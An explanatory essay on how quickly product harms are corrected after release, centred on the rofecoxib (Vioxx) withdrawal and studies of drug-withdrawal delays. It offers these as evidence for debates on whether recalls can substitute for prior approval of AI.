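# Product recalls and drug withdrawals as evidence on how fast harm is corrected after release

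## How correction after release works and how its speed is measured

A product recall is an effort to get back, repair or disable units that people already own, after the maker or a regulator has concluded that the product is dangerous. A withdrawal ends further supply, by the maker's choice or on a regulator's order, but by itself does nothing about the units customers already have. Both are ex post correction, meaning action against a product's harm after release. Ex ante control acts before release, and its best-known form is the approval a company must get before selling a new medicine.

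How much a withdrawal achieves on its own depends on how long the product lasts. Patients finish a packet of tablets within weeks, so ending supply soon ends use. Cars stay on the road for a decade or more, so ending sales of a faulty model would leave nearly all of the danger in place. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of household goods, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) those of vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) those of medicines and medical devices. According to a CPSC (2017) workshop notice, a recall generally consists of a public announcement and a remedy, which may be a repair, a replacement or a refund.

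Correction cannot begin until somebody notices the harm. Post-market surveillance means collecting and analysing evidence of harm once a product is in use, from doctors' reports of single cases to large studies of patient records. Investigators look for a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product is causing a particular harm. In its *Guidance for Industry* on monitoring drugs after approval, the FDA uses the term for a concern that adverse events are more frequent than expected. One well-documented report can be enough, particularly if the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again, or if the event is very rare without the drug.

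### The argument for relying on recalls

Some writers on technology policy think these tools are good enough that most new products need no prior approval. The best known is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He calls his position permissionless innovation, which R Street's *Weekend Interview* with him explains as the idea that society thrives when innovators can create without asking permission first. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

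In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) applies the idea to AI. He notes that the United States has no Federal Computer Commission, yet existing law still deals with the harms of computers and consumer electronics. Firms release products freely, and remedies follow when harm develops. He expects the same of AI. The remedies he lists include consumer protection law, product liability suits, insurance, civil rights statutes and, prominently, recalls. NHTSA, the FDA and CPSC can all remove products from the market when unforeseen problems appear, and he cites the February 2023 recall in which NHTSA had Tesla send a software update to more than 300,000 cars. He grants that some controls before release may become necessary, but argues for using existing remedies before adding new rules and agencies.

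*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law journal article, argues that the instinct to legislate for new technology is usually stronger than the justification for it. The article cites Thierer's 2014 book on the subject. In comments to the US government, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that waiting has an "option value", because regulators know least when they act early and the costs of a bad rule may be irreversible.

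Recall can stand in for prior approval only if someone notices the harm and stops it before much of it has happened, because a recall does nothing for people already harmed. Option value is also an argument for regulation, since an injury is usually harder to reverse than a regulation. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, starts from much the same uncertainty as critics of regulation such as Thierer, but recommends building strong regulators now, with flexible powers and access to the information they need, so that they can act quickly when something goes wrong. That would cost taxpayers money and, according to the essay, cost AI companies very little. Whether it would be enough depends on how fast harm is corrected, which can be measured from the records of older products.

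Thierer's three agencies work differently, which affects what their records can show. Household goods and cars generally go on sale in the United States without a regulator's approval, though in 2016 NHTSA raised the idea of prior approval for highly automated vehicles, a plan Thierer treats as an example of the precautionary approach. Medicines reach the public only after clinical trials and FDA review. The speed of a drug's withdrawal is therefore evidence about correction working alongside prior control. It cannot show how correction would handle the harms that the trials caught.

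### Why some harms appear only after release

Trials miss harms because they include too few people. If a drug harms a fraction p of those who take it, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate compatible with a trial with no observed harm is the one at which this chance is 5%. For small p, this happens when n times p is about 3, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and said it was valid for samples above 30.

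Even if no one in a trial of 3,000 patients has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 people affected among a million users.

Most drug programmes are smaller than that. The common standard for long-term medicines is *Population Exposure* (1995) from ICH, a body through which regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States harmonise their requirements. ICH expects a company to treat about 1,500 people in total before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. It acknowledges that if none of those 100 people has a serious event, this rules out only yearly rates above 3%, and it does not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

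The rule can also make a drug look safer than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a programme that follows 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, and sees no liver failure. The rule puts the upper limit on the rate at 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold without any cases appearing in the trials.

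A case of liver failure at least stands out when it occurs. A harm that patients often suffer anyway is harder to see, even when the drug adds many more cases of it. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) notes that investigators can interpret a case of aplastic anaemia, a rare failure of the bone marrow, without a control group, but need one to detect extra sudden deaths among people with heart disease. Suppose that 1% of patients would fall ill in a given year without the drug, and that the drug raises this to 1.5%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo, the expected counts are 22 or 23 cases against 15. Chance alone often produces a gap of about six between counts that small, so the trial could not show whether the drug was harmful. The painkiller rofecoxib did this kind of harm by raising the risk of heart attack. Long-term data seldom come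 from controlled trials, since in many development programmes, as the FDA observes, almost all long-term exposure comes from studies with no control group.

Trials also tend to leave out the very old and people who take several medicines, and drugs for life-threatening diseases reach the market on even thinner evidence. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, the FDA approved 52 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2020 through a route that accepts early evidence of benefit. It later took some safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Nearly all of these actions were new warnings, and only two were withdrawals for safety.

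### Three lags

Correction time has three parts. The detection lag runs from release to a recognised signal. The decision lag runs from that signal to the decision to stop, restrict or fix the product. The remedy lag runs from the decision until the units in use are fixed or out of use.

*How safe are new drugs?*, a study of 528 new substances approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, makes part of this division. It measures the time from approval to the first serious safety warning separately from the time between that warning and withdrawal. The first period is close to a detection lag, but a warning is itself a sort of decision, and regulators may have worried for some time before they issued it.

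The date of the signal is the hardest to establish. A company's engineers or scientists may hold evidence years before a regulator sees any. If the signal is dated to when the regulator learns of the problem, the maker's long silence is counted as slow detection, and the delay looks like bad luck. A better date is the earliest at which either the maker or a regulator had evidence strong enough to investigate. Internal documents may be the only way to establish that date, and they tend to come out only after lawsuits or inquiries. Cases without such documents may therefore show longer detection lags, and shorter decision lags, than they had.

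The three lags also have different causes. Better data shortens the detection lag but may do nothing for the other two. The decision lag depends on who would bear the losses from stopping and who has the authority to require it. The remedy lag depends on whether anyone can find the affected units.

### How harm accumulates

Length of delay is a poor measure of damage unless one also knows how many people were using the product in the meantime. Excess risk is how much likelier a harm is with the product than without it. Accumulated harm is the sum over time of units in use multiplied by excess risk:

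H = Σ N(t) × r(t)

Here N(t) is the number of units in use during period t, and r(t) is the excess risk per unit in that period.

A hypothetical product gains 1 million users a year and causes one extra case of harm for every 200 people who use it for a year, an excess risk of 0.5% per user-year. After two years it has 2 million users and has averaged 1 million, so the total exposure is 2 million user-years and there are 10,000 extra cases. After four years it has 4 million users and has averaged 2 million, which gives 8 million user-years and 40,000 extra cases. Doubling the delay quadruples the harm because it doubles both the average number of users and the number of years. If a product gains g users a year, has an excess risk of r per user-year and is stopped after T years, the number of extra cases is H = r × g × T² / 2.

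Harm rises with the square of the delay here because the number of users grew by the same amount each year. If the number of users had been constant, doubling the delay would only have doubled the harm. If it had doubled every year from launch, a four-year delay would have caused five times the harm of a two-year delay. If it had doubled every six months, the four-year delay would have caused seventeen times the harm.

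Growth also means that more cases occur during a later lag than during an earlier one of the same length. If the four years split evenly, with two years to find the signal and two to decide, 10,000 cases occur during the detection lag and 30,000 during the decision lag. By the end of the fourth year the product is causing 20,000 cases a year, so each further week of deliberation adds nearly 400.

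Those totals assume that all use stops on the day of the decision. If use instead falls evenly from 4 million to zero over two years, the remedy lag adds another 4 million user-years, or 20,000 cases. If use never falls, the product keeps causing 20,000 cases a year, and within two years it causes as many cases as it did in the four years before the decision.

Most real recalls fall somewhere between the two. The usual measure is the completion rate, the share of recalled units that owners or sellers repair, return or disable. Thierer cites a poll for CPSC in which 80% of consumers said they do everything a recall notice encourages, but completion rates are lower. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall rate of 65% across 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016, and that figure includes units still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, where they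 are easy to find. *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed* (2024), an analysis by the US safety charity Kids In Danger of the plans that recalling companies agree with CPSC, gives a rate of 22% for children's products already with consumers. The poll and the rates can both be right, since people can follow only the notices that reach them.

These rates also have flaws. A cot that its owner threw out years ago counts as uncorrected, although it endangers nobody. In a report to Congress on recall notices, CPSC warned that some people read the notice, judge the risk to be low and keep the product, so a low rate probably understates how well the notice worked. But those products are still in use and can still cause harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CPSC relied on these rates alone and might misjudge its recalls as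 a result. Still, the difference between full and partial completion is large enough to remain clear even if the rates are considerably off. The table follows the hypothetical product to the end of its tenth year and includes a case in which 65% of units leave use evenly over two years and the rest stay in use.

| What happens after the decision | Cases by year ten, decision after two years | Cases by year ten, decision after four years |
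|---|---|---|
| All units leave use at once | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| All units leave use over two years | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 65% leave use over two years, 35% stay | 44,500 | 95,000 |
| No units leave use | 90,000 | 160,000 |

A decision after four years followed by a complete two-year remedy results in 60,000 cases, compared with 90,000 for a decision after two years with no remedy. A quick decision does much less good if nobody can reach the units, which is the problem with copied software and with the downloaded weights (trained parameters) of AI models.

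The formula can mislead because it simplifies. Risk may rise the longer a person uses a product. It may also fall mostly on a small group who could avoid it after a warning, in which case a restriction would prevent most of the harm and sacrifice far less of the benefit than a withdrawal. The formula is also a poor guide to a product whose danger is one rare and very large accident, because such a product has a clean record until the accident happens. It also counts only harm, but withdrawing a drug that prevents three deaths for every one it causes would do more harm than keeping it on the market. Prior approval can also deprive people of benefits. If a regulator holds back a useful product for two years, one can estimate the loss by replacing excess risk in the formula with benefit per user-year.

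## The painkiller rofecoxib, 1999–2004

Rofecoxib was a painkiller, used mostly for arthritis, that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2004) wrote that more than 80 million patients had taken it by then and that annual sales had passed $2.5 billion. He called it the largest prescription-drug withdrawal in history. Researchers have since reviewed the trials and patient records to work out when the evidence of harm was strong enough to act on.

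Merck sold rofecoxib as a painkiller that spared the stomach. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's defences and can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib acted mainly on COX-2. But Karha and Topol (2004) explain in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that both enzymes also affect clotting. COX-1 helps to make thromboxane, which causes blood platelets to clump together, and COX-2 helps to make prostacyclin, which prevents clumping. In theory, a drug that suppresses only COX-2 makes clots more likely.

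The trials behind rofecoxib's approval were poorly suited to detecting a heart attack risk because they lasted three to six months and enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease. Doctors were also unlikely to blame a painkiller for a heart attack, because heart attacks are common.

### The VIGOR trial and the naproxen dispute

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. It gave 4,047 people with rheumatoid arthritis 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, a high dose, and 4,029 others 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. The trial had no placebo group and excluded anyone who was taking aspirin or had had a heart attack, a stroke or bypass surgery.

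*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the whole drug class, reports that serious damage to the stomach and gut was about half as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen. But about 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen (0.5% against 0.1%). The rate of cardiovascular events of all kinds was 2.38 times as high on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00), and the rates in the two groups began to diverge within about a month.

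Merck submitted the results to the FDA in June 2000 (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). A fivefold difference in heart attacks was large enough to investigate, so the signal dates from June 2000 at the latest, 13 months after approval. Merck, which ran the trial, must have seen it a little earlier.

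Merck said that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that rofecoxib had not caused them. The idea had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, stops platelets from clumping, and rofecoxib does not. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible for the difference. Merck's researchers described the result in their paper as a reduction in heart attacks on naproxen and did not discuss the possibility that rofecoxib had increased them.

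The size of the difference was a problem for this explanation. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 16 of the 20 heart attacks expected in its group, or 80%. Nobody had shown that naproxen protected the heart at all. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) later combined 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen cut the risk of heart attack by about 14%. A drug with no effect on the heart would then have a relative risk of about 1.16 (1 / 0.86) compared with naproxen. The paper also found that studies funded by Merck tended to show a larger benefit from naproxen than other studies did.

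Some of this evidence arrived while the drug was still on sale. In 2002 a team at Vanderbilt University published a study of people aged 50 to 84 in Tennessee's Medicaid health programme for people on low incomes. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the team compared 24,132 people who took rofecoxib with 202,916 who took no painkiller of this type and 151,728 who took ibuprofen, naproxen or celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. New users of high-dose rofecoxib had 1.93 times non-users' risk of serious heart disease. The team could confirm only a mild protective effect from naproxen.

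According to Topol's *Failing the Public Health*, Merck always replied that such studies were flawed and that only randomised trials could settle the question. The objection had some merit, because doctors decide who gets a drug and may give it to people who are already at higher risk. *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* (Florentinus, Heerdink and colleagues, 2005) found this in Dutch general practice. Patients starting rofecoxib were twice as likely to have a history of stomach trouble as those starting other painkillers, and patients with stomach trouble were also more likely to have heart disease. The observational studies also did not all agree. One listed by Karha and Topol, with about 12,000 rofecoxib users in Ontario, found no increase in heart attacks.

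Merck was the company best placed to run the trial it said was necessary. In 2001, Topol's group had called for a trial designed to test the heart risks of these drugs. Merck did not run one in patients with heart disease, and the FDA did not require it to.

### The 2002 label, APPROVe and the withdrawal

An FDA reviewer finished assessing rofecoxib's cardiovascular data in February 2001. In April 2002, 22 months after Merck submitted the VIGOR trial to the FDA, the drug's label began to include information about the risk of heart attack and stroke. Merck could now also promote rofecoxib as easier on the gut than naproxen, although Worst Pills, Best Pills noted that the FDA did not let the company remove the standard warning about stomach damage.

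The label change was a weak remedy. Merck was spending more than $100 million a year on advertising to consumers, and sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003. In the European health records that Patadia and colleagues studied, use of rofecoxib peaked in the first quarter of 2004, almost two years after the American label changed.

Merck stopped selling rofecoxib because of a trial called APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), which tested whether the drug could stop bowel polyps from growing back. The trial enrolled 2,587 patients at 108 centres, according to Health Imaging's *Lancet* report on the final results, and gave them either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for three years. In an early report, 45 patients on rofecoxib (3.5%) and 25 on placebo (1.9%) had a cardiovascular event. The published rates, cited in *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*,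 were 1.5 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the result.

Merck said it was withdrawing the drug because other treatments were available and the data raised questions. It also said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If that was right, the short trials before 2004 could not have revealed the danger, and the drug had not harmed most patients, who took it for much less time.

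Other evidence points to an earlier start. The groups in VIGOR had diverged within about a month. APPROVe had so few events in its first 18 months that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. In the Californian records described below, patients on rofecoxib who fell ill had taken it for an average of about 113 days. The drug's effect may still have depended somewhat on duration. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, found a clear increase in risk among British patients only after three months of continuous use, which is still much earlier than 18 months.

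The withdrawal took effect quickly. Patadia and colleagues recorded no heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib after the end of 2004. The three lags therefore differed greatly in length.

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Approval, May 1999 | VIGOR results at the FDA, June 2000 | 13 months |
| Decision | June 2000 | Withdrawal, September 2004 | 51 months (22 months to the new label) |
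| Remedy | September 2004 | End of recorded use | 3 months at most |

### How early the evidence was strong enough

Jüni and colleagues asked what a regulator would have seen if it had combined the rofecoxib trials as their results came in. They did a cumulative meta-analysis, which updates the combined estimate after each new trial. They included 18 randomised trials in patients with arthritis or back pain, all sponsored by Merck, and entered each one in the year its safety data first became available, whether through the FDA, a conference or a journal.

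The trials before VIGOR had 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks in total, with no sign of a difference between rofecoxib and the comparison groups. VIGOR added 24 heart attacks. By the end of 2000 the total was 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The last trials, in 2001, brought the total to 64 heart attacks, 52 in patients on rofecoxib and 12 in the comparison groups, and the relative risk barely changed, at 2.24. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

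Merck's own researchers had pooled its trials in 2001 and 2002. One analysis showed no increase in cardiovascular risk, and the other showed an increase only where the comparison drug was naproxen. Jüni and colleagues suggested that Merck had diluted the effect by counting heart attacks together with other events and by including cases that no independent committee had checked. In trials with such a committee the relative risk was 3.88, while the other trials showed no increase.

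However, their figures do not entirely rule out Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart. When they separated the trials by comparison group, the relative risk of heart attack was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other painkillers and 1.04 against placebo. Chance could easily have produced this pattern, because there were so few heart attacks in the placebo trials that the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12. But it is also what one would expect if Merck were right.

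Comparing rofecoxib with a placebo is a better test than comparing it with naproxen. In 2009 Ross and colleagues pooled patient-level data from all 30 randomised, placebo-controlled trials that Merck had conducted before the withdrawal, with 20,152 participants in total. They counted deaths from any cause and cardiovascular events caused by clots, and calculated what the combined result would have been as each trial finished.

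| Data up to | Relative risk against placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The increase became statistically significant by the usual threshold in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, and was clearer by April 2002, when the label changed. Merck had these data, some of which it had never published, so evidence from its own trials already cast doubt on its naproxen explanation.

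This kind of analysis looks stronger in hindsight than it would have at the time. Recalculating a result after every trial gives it more chances to cross the threshold for statistical significance by luck, so a cautious statistician would have asked for stronger evidence than a result that only just reached it. This weakens the case for withdrawing the drug in June 2001, but it matters much less for restricting the drug or starting a proper trial of its effects on the heart, because VIGOR was already reason enough to do either.

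### How many people rofecoxib harmed

The best-known estimate comes from *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), by David Graham, an official in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, and his colleagues. They ran a nested case-control study using the records of Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats more than 6 million people in California. This kind of study starts from a defined group of people, finds those who fell ill, and compares each of them with similar members of the group who had not.

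Graham's team studied 1,394,764 adults who had filled a prescription for a painkiller of this type between 1999 and 2001. Among them the team found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, meaning a sudden cardiac death or a heart attack that led to hospital admission. They matched each case with up to four controls of the same age, sex and region, for a total of 31,496 controls. On the relevant date, 68 of the cases and 196 of the controls were taking rofecoxib.

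Press accounts have differed on what the study's 34% increase in risk refers to. In the paper, it is the increase for people taking rofecoxib relative to people whose last supply of any such painkiller had run out more than 60 days earlier. *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx*, a trade report in Pink Sheet, makes the same comparison. The confidence interval is 0.98 to 1.82, which just includes no effect. Compared with people taking celecoxib, the increase was 59% (interval 1.10 to 2.32). At high doses the risk was 3.58 times that on celecoxib, but this is based on only 10 cases and 8 controls.

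The same paper's estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases in the United States does not use any of these results. Graham (2004) made this point to the Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*. He and his colleagues calculated the estimate from four other numbers.

1. US pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions from 1999 to September 2004, of which 17.6% were for high doses.
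2. The relative risk of a heart attack was 2 at the standard dose, from APPROVe.
3. It was 5 at high doses, from VIGOR.
4. Without rofecoxib, between 7.9 and 12.4 of every 1,000 such patients would have had a heart attack each year. The two rates come from other studies of people taking painkillers.

Estimating the number of cases from these figures also requires the total time people spent taking the drug. The paper does not give this total, but its results imply about 7.3 million person-years, or 25 days per prescription. A relative risk of 2 means one extra case for every case that would have happened anyway, and a relative risk of 5 means four extra cases.

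| Step | Lower rate (7.9 per 1,000) | Higher rate (12.4 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose: 6.0 million person-years × rate × 1 | 47,500 | 74,600 |
| High dose: 1.3 million person-years × rate × 4 | 40,600 | 63,700 |
| Total excess cases | 88,000 | 138,000 |

The gap between 138,000 and the published 140,000 is due to rounding. High doses made up less than a fifth of use but account for nearly half of the total, so the result depends heavily on the relative risk of 5. That figure is based on 24 heart attacks in a comparison with naproxen. If naproxen protected even slightly against heart attacks, 5 is too high.

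The calculation also assumes that the risk starts with the first tablet and that ordinary patients run the same relative risk as those in trials. *Cardiovascular risk and inhibition of cyclooxygenase* (McGettigan and Henry, 2006), a review of the observational studies of these drugs, found a 33% increase in cardiovascular risk at 25 mg a day and more than a doubling at higher doses, according to Patient Care, a magazine for doctors. With these more cautious relative risks of 1.33 and 2 in place of 2 and 5, the same method gives about 26,000 to 41,000 excess cases.

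The background rate matters as much, and Graham's choice of rate looks sound. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues pooled, the typical rate of heart attacks in the comparison groups was 1.45 per 1,000 patient-years, because Merck had mostly enrolled people with healthy hearts. In the Tennessee records the rate was eight times higher, and more than 40% of rofecoxib users there had a history of cardiovascular disease. At a relative risk of 2.24, one year of treatment would cause one extra heart attack for every 556 patients like those in the trials, but one for every 70 patients like those in Tennessee.

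Graham told the Senate that 30 to 40% of the excess cases had probably died, which would be about 26,000 to 56,000 people on his range. Of the Californian cases, 27% died. The worldwide figure of 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events that Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention is almost certainly too high. It comes from multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users, but patients in APPROVe were meant to take the drug for three years, and the average user took it for far less. Even cautious assumptions give a total of tens of thousands of cases in the United States, and more than 100,000 is possible.

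Most of this harm came after Merck submitted the VIGOR trial to the FDA, in the thirteenth of the drug's 64 months on sale. If pharmacies had dispensed the same number of prescriptions every month, 80% of them, or about 85 million, would have come after the submission. If prescriptions had grown steadily from zero, as in the harm formula's simplest case, the share would be 96%, or about 102 million. The true figure probably lies between the two, since sales of a new drug usually climb quickly and then level off. Applied to Graham's lower estimate, these shares give 70,000 to 84,000 excess cases after the signal had reached the FDA.

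### The 2007 law and Sentinel

When the VIGOR results arrived, the FDA had few options between persuasion and withdrawal. It generally had to negotiate label changes with the company, and it could not make the maker of an ordinary approved drug run a new safety trial. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency power to require trials after approval when a safety signal appears, to order label changes, and to make companies adopt plans for managing a drug's risks. These powers address the decision lag, which caused most of the delay with rofecoxib. They would have let the FDA require, in 2000 or 2001, the heart trial that Merck never ran.

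Congress also told the FDA to build a system for monitoring drugs through routine health data. The agency had relied mainly on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. The new system, Sentinel, dates from 2008 and searches insurers' records of diagnoses and prescriptions, which stay with the organisations that hold them. By 2016 it covered 178 million people. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Postmarket Sequential Database Surveillance of Medical Products*, Maro (2012) treats it as a supplement to the FDA's older methods. In Sentinel's first decade, the FDA used it mainly to check suspicions it already had. As late as December 2018, the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2018) held a workshop, under an agreement with the FDA, on how to use the system to find harms that were not already suspected.

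Several teams have used old records to test whether such a system would have detected the harm from rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues searched seven databases in four European countries, covering about 30 million people, and found that a strong association with heart attacks appeared in the third quarter of 2000. In the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports, the same association did not cross the threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the heart attacks in those reports had happened before the withdrawal, but doctors and patients reported most of them afterwards, once publicity had made them aware of the risk.

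The European result may be too optimistic. Patadia and colleagues used a method that did not adjust for differences between patients, and they acknowledge that getting access to the records would have added six months to a year. Signals appeared later in two other tests. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two designs on British general practice records. One compared patients who had heart attacks, strokes or heart failure with matched patients who had not, and a signal appeared three years after launch. The other compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, which removes fixed differences between people, and a signal appeared after two years. Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that this second design exaggerates the risk while a drug's sales are rising. Danish researchers obtained signals after 1.5 years with a similar design and 3.5 years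 with a conventional one.

These teams already knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator screening thousands of combinations would also have had to deal with false alarms. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested this problem on a small scale by replaying the records of nine American health plans as if they were arriving in real time. It found signals for four of five known drug harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and none for two drug–event pairs included as controls. Two controls are too few to show how often such a system would raise false alarms in practice.

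Linked records would have produced a usable signal up to four years sooner than spontaneous reports. But VIGOR gave the FDA a signal 13 months after the drug's release, earlier than any of these methods would have. Records would have been more useful in 2001 or 2002, when Merck was still attributing the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR to a protective effect of naproxen. By then, they could have given the FDA a comparison between ordinary patients who took rofecoxib and those who did not.

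## How long drug withdrawals have taken since 1950

Merck took 51 months to withdraw rofecoxib after the VIGOR results reached the FDA. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson measured how long such delays have usually been in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015). They looked for every prescription medicine that a company or regulator anywhere had withdrawn between 1950 and 2013 because of deaths, searching the World Health Organization's list of products that governments have banned or restricted, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks on side effects. They found 407 withdrawn products, and sources gave death as a reason for 95 of them. Liver damage accounted for 25 of the 95, heart damage for 18 and suppressed breathing, always after an overdose, for 10.

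Researchers recorded when each drug was launched, when someone first reported a death, and when a country first withdrew it. The time from launch to the first reported death shows roughly how long it took to detect the harm, and the time from that report to the withdrawal shows roughly how long it took to decide to withdraw the drug.

Drugs launched more recently had deaths reported sooner after launch and were withdrawn sooner. But the time from the first reported death to withdrawal did not shorten consistently over 60 years. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 (38%) left the market within a year of the first reported death, 12 (15%) during the second year and 38 (47%) later than that. Rofecoxib took 51 months, counted from a trial result, which would put it in the last of these groups.

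Overdose deaths raise the average delay before withdrawal. Twelve of the 95 drugs were withdrawn because of overdose deaths, on average 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed at normal doses. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug withdrawal delays are causing avoidable deaths, investigation finds* gave four years as the average for all the drugs, but combining the two groups gives about five.

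Seventy-nine withdrawals (83%) were based only on case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Randomised trials supported eight withdrawals and case-control studies three. Case reports work well when a death is unusual and happens soon after the drug is given, as when one patient died within minutes of an injection of a diagnostic agent. They are much weaker evidence that a drug caused a common event such as a heart attack.

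### The same drug in different countries

A withdrawal usually takes effect in one country at a time. According to Onakpoya and colleagues, only 26 of the 95 drugs left every market where they had been sold. Another 16 stayed on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

The painkiller metamizole was withdrawn particularly slowly. Doctors reported the first death in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden let it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India banned it in 2013, 61 years after the first reported death, and elsewhere it stayed on sale with a changed label. Metamizole can cause agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of white blood cells that leaves patients open to infection. Countries disagreed partly because researchers disputed whether this happens more often in some countries than in others.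 A dangerous drug may also stay on sale because it is cheaper than the alternatives, and poorer countries have less capacity to restrict such drugs.

Rich countries also disagree about which drugs to withdraw. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Of those that have not returned, 25 are still on sale in at least one European Union country, and the FDA itself had withdrawn 15 of these. A drug's decision lag therefore depends on which country's decision one counts. Onakpoya and colleagues used the earliest withdrawal in any country, so their figures show the shortest delay.

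### Whether withdrawals have become faster

In 2016 the same Oxford team published a larger review, of 462 products withdrawn because of any adverse reaction. It reached much the same conclusion, that reports of harm came sooner after launch but the time from report to withdrawal had not fallen consistently. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, used the review's data to argue that every delay had shortened dramatically. Rawson, a consultant who has also worked in the drug industry, objected that 187 of the products dated from before 1961, some of them from before 1900, when doctors still relied on bleeding and purging. 1961 was the year of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. The disaster led many countries to set up agencies to monitor drugs.

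Rawson grouped the products by launch date. The table gives his medians in years.

| Launched | Products | Launch to first report of harm | First report to withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 | 37 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Part of this improvement comes from the dates that such lists cover. A list that runs from the 1950s to 2013 can include a drug launched in 2003 only if it was withdrawn within ten years, and a drug launched in 1900 only if it stayed on sale for at least half a century. Recent drugs on the list would therefore have shorter times to withdrawal than very old ones even if regulators had become no faster.

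Suppose that regulators never improved, and that withdrawals were always spread evenly over the 30 years after launch. For drugs launched in 1983, a list ending in 2013 would include every withdrawal, with an average delay of 15 years. For drugs launched in 2003, it would include only the third of withdrawals that came within ten years, with an average delay of 5 years. The average delay on the list would fall by two-thirds even though withdrawals were no faster.

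The fairest comparison in Rawson's table is between withdrawn drugs launched in 1961–1975 and those launched in 1976–1990, because the table covers at least 23 years after every launch in both groups. About a quarter of the earlier group took 22 years or more to be withdrawn. If withdrawal times had not changed, at most about a quarter of the later group's withdrawals would be missing from the table. Without its slowest quarter, the earlier group's median would still be at least 10 years, because only a quarter of the group was withdrawn within 10 years. The later group's median is 6 years, so some of the improvement in the time from launch to withdrawal is probably real.

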